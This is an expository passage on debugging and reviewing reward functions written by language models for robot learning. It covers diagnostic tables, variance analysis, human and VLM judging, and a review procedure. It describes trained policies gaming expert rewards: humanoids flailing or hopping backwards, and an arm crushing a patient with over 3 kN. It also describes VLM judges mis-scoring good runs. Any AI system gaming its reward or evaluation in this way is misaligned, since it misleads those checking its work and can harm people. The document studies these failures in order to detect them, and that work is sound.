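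Training for longer is another simple check. With its standard reward, the one-legged robot Hopper scored 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. Using the extra 600 episodes for reward repair instead gave 525, so short training was the main problem. But on DoorKey 8×8, 1,500 extra episodes with the sparse reward raised success only from 2.3% to 4.7%.

Testing a second algorithm helps find the cause of a failure because a reward that works with one algorithm can fail with another, as Booth and colleagues found in Hungry-Thirsty. If the generated reward fails with two algorithms and a known-good reward works with both, the generated reward is very probably at fault. If it fails with only one of them, switching algorithms may take less work than writing a new reward. Wang and colleagues used only PPO, so some of the failures they attribute to rewards may be specific to that algorithm.

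Several seeds are necessary as well, but they are hard to interpret if each seed also gets its own generated reward. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues trained each of five rewards with each of five seeds. In general, the variance of the success rate S splits into two parts:

Var(S) = Var_R(E[S | R]) + E_R(Var(S | R))

The variance in success comes partly from differences in average success between rewards and partly from differences between policies trained with the same reward. Differences between rewards accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance on DoorKey 8×8, 50% on KeyCorridor, 19% on Reacher and 7% on Hopper. These estimates are rough, and the interval for KeyCorridor runs from 0% to 90%, but the DoorKey result is fairly clear.

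When rewards differ this much, as in LEARN-Opt's uneven runs, it makes sense to generate several and keep the best. On DoorKey 8×8, choosing the best of three drafts after short trials raised success from 58% to 92%. When most of the variation comes from training, a new reward is less likely to help.

Once the reward seems the most likely cause, comparing returns, as in the checks before training, can narrow down the fault. If the trained policy's failed runs have higher returns than a run that completes the task, the reward favours the wrong behaviour and needs different terms or weights. If the successful run has the higher return, the policy did not learn to complete the task, and better guidance, an easier starting point or longer training may help.

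### A diagnostic table

The table starts from signs visible in an ordinary training log. It won't catch a policy that succeeds in a way nobody wanted, because that policy's statistics can look normal.

| Sign | Likely causes | Test | Repair and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success always near zero | Weak learner, missing observation, no guidance between steps, or a template without the necessary term | Train with a known-good reward, then give the policy more of the state | Rewrite the reward only if the learner and observations pass. On LIMEN's medium task, adding observations to the search raised success from 19% to 99%. |
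| A component never changes | Wrong variable name, a condition the agent never meets, a poor scale, or a bonus the policy earns in full from the start | Compute the component on a scripted run that should change it | Correct the name, condition or scale, but keep a bonus that is already doing its job. In Minecraft, code review raised success from 35.1% to 40.5%. |
| One component dominates | Too large a weight, or a small payment on every step | Add up each component over a whole run and compare it with the reward for success | Rescale it, pay it once per milestone, or use potential-based shaping. Dropping a per-step bonus and rewarding new progress took one DoorKey search from 29% to 67%. |
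| High reward with low success | The reward pays more for failing than for finishing, or the success signal is broken or missing | Compare the returns of successful and failed runs, and check that the success signal can be positive | Change what the reward pays for. Using progress as a potential instead of a direct reward stopped success from declining during training. |
| Large variation between seeds | Each seed has a different reward, training is unstable, or trials are too short to choose well | Train several rewards with the same set of seeds | Keep the best of several rewards if they differ, or stabilise training if they don't. Longer trials may also help: on KeyCorridor, going from 500 to 800 episodes raised success from 40% to 100%, though with only three seeds. |

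## Checking that a high score means the intended behaviour

A task description usually states a result but not how to reach it. In Eureka, for example, the humanoid's one-sentence task is to run as fast as possible. Human readers assume that the robot should face forward, use both legs and control its arms, so nobody writes that down. Reward code doesn't include these assumptions unless someone adds them, and if it measures only forward speed, every way of moving at that speed earns the same reward. Expert rewards have this problem too, because engineers can only penalise the odd behaviour they think of. A humanoid that throws its package to the target, as in *RDA*, is easy to spot. Spotting many other cases requires watching the robot or reading its force sensors.

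### What two viewers saw

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched 257 clips, each showing one run of a policy from the methods they were comparing. They could read the task description but didn't know which method had produced the clip. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did so the way the viewer expected) on five-point scales. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's score for the same run, both rescaled to between 0 and 1.

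| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On Meta-World, where a drawer, for example, is either open or closed, the viewers and the score mostly agreed. The correlations were low on Assistax and HumanoidBench, for opposite reasons. On Assistax, the viewers were too generous. They saw the arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the skin, so the coded score is probably closer to the truth. On HumanoidBench, the score rewarded upright forward movement that the viewers did not accept as walking or crawling.

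Both low figures are imprecise. The interval for Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76, and the HumanoidBench figure comes from only two tasks, with most ratings near the bottom of the scale. Both viewers were authors who knew the purpose of the study. On the few clips they both rated, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, so people may disagree about what looks natural. The viewers hardly disagreed about the humanoids, however. They gave the lowest possible score in 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, and marked all 73 as high-confidence.

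Across all the benchmarks, the viewers gave 75 clips a high completion rating, and 11 of those (15%) had a low naturalness rating.

### Tricks that satisfy an expert reward

The expert reward for walking in HumanoidBench combines an upright posture, a forward speed of about 1 m/s and low motor effort. Nine of the 67 filmed HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% on the expert reward, but viewers judged all nine unnatural, and some of these policies flailed wildly. To test whether training was responsible, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place, and both earned about as much expert reward as the trained policies.

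The wording of the walking task helps explain the hopping. *MVR* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes the goal as a steady speed along a fixed axis of the simulated world, regardless of which way the robot faces. Rocking can earn reward if the code rewards forward speed without penalising backward speed. A robot that spends half its time moving each way then gets half of the available speed reward but ends up where it started. Potential-based shaping would give it no reward for the round trip.

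Other expert rewards in this benchmark have weaknesses too. *MVR* excludes several tasks as poorly designed, including one where the robot should lift a barbell but the reward gives no suitable signal for lifting it. *HumanoidBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, describes a hurdles task in which the trained robot runs at the right speed but never learns to jump. It settles into a pose that lets it hit the hurdle without ending the run.

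The most worrying example comes from Assistax, where a robot arm has to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the expert reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The BIRD researchers say this is enough to cause severe pain, citing an ISO specification for robots that work alongside people. Simulations can exaggerate brief peaks in contact force, but even a tenth of that force would be roughly the weight of 30 kg on the arm.

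The expert reward for scratching does include contact force. It probably failed to prevent the crushing because training maximises a sum over 1,000 steps, so one violent moment lowers the total only slightly if the other steps go well. The same policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward based on human preferences.

These cases limit what a comparison can establish when success is measured by return under the expert reward, because a policy can win by exploiting that reward more thoroughly. A search that ranks candidates by this return will select such policies whenever they appear. BIRD's highest-ranked method, ERA-S, used this ranking on HumanoidBench and Assistax, so its scores there don't show that its robots walk or scratch acceptably. The expert reward is still useful as a minimum requirement, since a policy that scores badly on it has usually failed at the task too.

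The BIRD researchers expect the gap between score and naturalness to widen as search methods improve. That is plausible, but their study doesn't test it. Nearly every humanoid clip got the lowest naturalness rating whatever its score, so the ratings can't show whether more optimisation makes the movement less natural.

### Why a VLM judge struggles with good policies

A VLM that watches the rollouts could in principle notice what the score misses. BIRD compared completion ratings from people and from its judge, Claude Opus 5, with the benchmark scores, grouping the clips by low, middle and high score. The human ratings were off by about 0.23 on average in all three groups. The judge was as accurate as people on low-scoring clips and slightly more accurate on middle-scoring ones, but its average error rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring clips.

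The high-scoring clips include flailing humanoids, and a judge that didn't label these as walking would be counted as wrong. This may explain some of the judge's error, but it can't explain the difference between that error and the human viewers'. The viewers didn't label the flailing as walking either, and their error stayed near 0.23.

When a method relies on the judge to choose between candidates, the judge's accuracy matters most once several candidates are already good. Suppose two policies have true scores of 0.65 and 0.95, and the judge's errors are random and roughly normal. With an average error of 0.23, the judge ranks the better policy first about 77% of the time. With an average error of 0.42, this falls to 66%, where chance would give 50%. The search then keeps the worse candidate more often and may stop improving. The effect would be smaller if the judge underrated all good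 policies by the same amount, because their order would stay the same. The average error alone doesn't show whether the errors are random or shared by all good policies.

Studies of real robots suggest that VLM-based judges are particularly weak at assessing contact. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where the outcome depends on contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to report success, and longer reasoning didn't help.

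VLMs can also report contact that never happened. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), some models described a robot as having touched and tried to grasp an object in more than half of the runs where it had touched nothing.

Judges are not all biased in the same direction. *OSCAR* (2026) checked GPT-5 against human labels on 100 real-robot clips, half of them successes. The model agreed with the labels on 78 clips, but it marked about a third of the successes as failures and only a tenth of the failures as successes. A reward designer therefore has to measure both kinds of error for each judge and task.

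Reward models that estimate progress can also reward unintended behaviour. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three of these models against human preferences between pairs of real-robot runs. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% for tool use. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' rewards kept rising as the lid moved towards the table. Training a policy on such rewards can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites an experiment in which optimising a policy against a fixed learned reward raised both the policy's success rate and the number of failures involving the wrong object.

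The most direct remedy is to give the judge the measurements it can't get from the video. The BIRD researchers recommend this, such as supplying velocity when the task is about speed. They include state values in their own recipe but did not test that choice separately. The clearest evidence comes from Gran Turismo, where adding game data to the video brought the model's choices closer to people's. Improving the video helps less. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped it to the part that decides the outcome, their best judge gained about two percentage points. Examples of failure may also help, since Tian and colleagues found that showing a model videos of real failures brought its rankings closer to people's.

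### Comments from a person

Ma and colleagues tested human comments in Eureka by training the simulated humanoid to run. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16. A person then watched the resulting policy and described what was wrong in everyday language, and this description replaced the training statistics.

1. The first reward was mostly forward speed, with penalties for energy use and falling. The robot moved in squat jumps, and the person asked for running.
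2. GPT-4 added terms meant to reward alternating legs and an upright torso and to penalise jumping. The robot now alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck.
3. GPT-4 added a penalty for a low torso and a reward for height. The robot hopped on one foot.
4. GPT-4 added a penalty meant to discourage unequal use of the legs, but dropped the one for a low torso. The person noticed and asked for it back.
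5. GPT-4 restored the penalty.

Most of the 20 viewers mentioned earlier preferred this robot to the faster one. They were students from outside the project and saw the two videos in random order. The test compared only one pair of policies, so it is evidence that comments can produce a gait people prefer, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

The code also contains a mistake that the comments did not address. The jumping term counts feet off the ground but adds up the count over every simulated copy of the robot, so each copy receives the same penalty whether it jumps or not. This is the shape error described in the checks before training. It may have contributed to the hopping in the third round, since a robot hopping on one foot often has both feet in the air. Watching the robot reveals the hopping, but reading or testing the code is the quickest way to find a mistake like this.

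### Safety wording in the prompt

A designer who foresees a problem can mention it in the prompt before the search starts. DrEureka's prompt, for example, includes a safety instruction, without which the robot dog could not walk on the real track. Ma and colleagues considered adding penalties to a finished reward instead, but a person would have to define each one, and a penalty with too large a weight can make the robot overcautious. When the prompt asks for safety, the model can balance the safety terms against the rest of the reward as it writes them.

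The wording affects which rewards the model writes, but F still determines which one is selected. If F measures only speed, the candidate with the weakest safety terms may well score highest. It is safer to discard every candidate whose trained policy exceeds a force or torque limit and rank only the rest.

### Rewards for the order and manner of subtasks

Some instructions about how to do a task depend on what the agent has just done or is about to do. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, argue that an ordinary reward function can't express all of these. Their method, L2HR, has a language model write two rewards for an agent that first chooses a subtask and then carries it out:

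r_H(o⁻, s, o) and r_L(s, o, a)

Here s is the state, a the action, o the current subtask and o⁻ the previous one. The high-level reward r_H concerns which subtask to choose next, and the low-level reward r_L how to carry it out. Both are added to existing rewards for completing the task and its subtasks.

Suppose a rescue robot has to deliver two food parcels and two medical kits, and the user wants it to keep delivering one type while any remain. The robot has delivered one of each and is at the drop-off point. It should now fetch the remaining item of whichever type it delivered last. The state is the same whether that was food or a medical kit, so a reward r(s, a) must assign each action the same value in both cases. The high-level reward can differ between the two cases because it takes o⁻ as an input.

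Qian and colleagues' proof of this applies the earlier argument about hidden variables to the previous subtask, which isn't an input to the reward. An ordinary reward could express the same preference if the state included the last delivery. The limitation therefore comes from missing information, and the two-level structure is one convenient way to supply it. The same reasoning applies to preferences that depend on the current subtask, such as avoiding a stool only on the way to pick up or put down an egg.

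The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o in three simulated settings, generating 24 candidates for each kind of reward. The table gives the share of policies that followed the preference as well as possible, counting only those that completed the task.

| Setting and preference | Ordinary reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finish one type of supply before switching | 13% | 77% |
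| Rescue: avoid danger zones while carrying supplies | 63% | 77% |
| Household: alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 88% |
| Household: avoid the stool when handling eggs | 0% | 75% |
| Kitchen: chop ingredients in a set order | 10% | 93% |

The kitchen result is the best evidence of how easy the rewards are to write, because an ordinary reward could also express that preference. To do so, it had to infer from grid positions which ingredient the agent was chopping, and only one candidate managed this. The two-level reward could refer directly to a subtask named "chop onion". The comparison is uneven, though, because the prompt for the ordinary reward left out the list of subtasks. Giving the ordinary reward the current and previous subtasks as variables would separate the benefit of that information from the benefit of having two rewards.

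Qian and colleagues also recruited 40 people online to watch the rescue and kitchen agents, and kept the data from the 30 who passed checks that they had understood the instructions. These participants, who didn't know how the researchers had designed each reward, rated the agents' behaviour from 1 to 5. For keeping to one type of supply, the ratings were 4.76 with the two-level reward and 2.42 with the ordinary one. For following the chopping order, they were 4.47 and 1.70. Ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar with both rewards.

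This is good evidence that the method helps agents follow written instructions. But the method wouldn't have stopped the humanoid from hopping backwards unless the user had thought to rule that out.

### A review procedure

No single remedy covers every case, so a review needs to combine measurements, videos and at least one score that the search has not influenced. The cases above suggest the following steps.

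Before the search, designers can test the score on a few scripted policies that plainly don't do the task, such as standing still, rocking or moving backwards. If one comes close to the passing score, they should change the score or stop treating it as the standard.

**One measure should stay out of the search.** The reward writer, the judge and whoever selects candidates should not see it. It should measure something the user cares about that the main score ignores. The table gives some possibilities.

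| Task | Score used in the search | Limits to log | Measure to keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | Forward speed | Joint torque and speed, hard impacts | Angle between the robot's heading and its direction of travel |
| Scratching an arm | Time with the tool on the itch | Force on the person | Ratings from people who did not help with the design |
| Lifting a cube | Time at the marker | Grip force, gripper speed | How far other objects on the table moved |

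If the main score keeps rising while this measure falls, the search has probably started to exploit the score. Anyone who then uses this measure to choose between candidates needs a new measure for the final test.

**Logging the peak of each physical quantity as well as its average reveals brief extremes.** A single step at 3,000 N among 999 steps at 2 N gives an average of about 5 N, which looks harmless. Limits on these peaks should come from the robot's specifications and, where people are involved, from safety standards. Any run that exceeds a limit needs review, however well it scores.

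**Choosing which videos to watch.** The videos reviewed for each finalist should include the highest-scoring run, a typical run, the worst run, any run that broke a limit, the runs on which the VLM and the coded score disagree most, and some chosen at random. If 15% of runs have a visible fault, ten random videos have an 80% chance of including at least one faulty run, and 20 have a 96% chance. If only 1% of runs have a fault, 20 videos give an 18% chance, so reviewers need the logs to catch rare faults.

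**The viewer should be able to see the outcome.** In BIRD's study, the VLM scored clips whose camera angle hid the important part, and the researchers noticed only when they looked at the clips themselves and rendered them again. Viewers should rate each run before they see its score. A second viewer is useful for rating naturalness, where BIRD's two viewers agreed less. Rechecking only the ratings that viewers were least sure of isn't enough, because in BIRD's data these were no less accurate than the medium-confidence ratings, although the differences were small compared with the noise.

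Evaluators should test the VLM judge on labelled runs that include clear failures, near misses and several good runs of different quality, and count false passes and false rejections separately. A judge that can't rank the good runs by quality shouldn't be used to pick the winner.

**The review needs repeating from the start after each fix.** Every round of comments on the running humanoid changed how it moved, and one revision removed an earlier fix. A written list of past faults, with a test for each where possible, makes it easier to notice when one returns.
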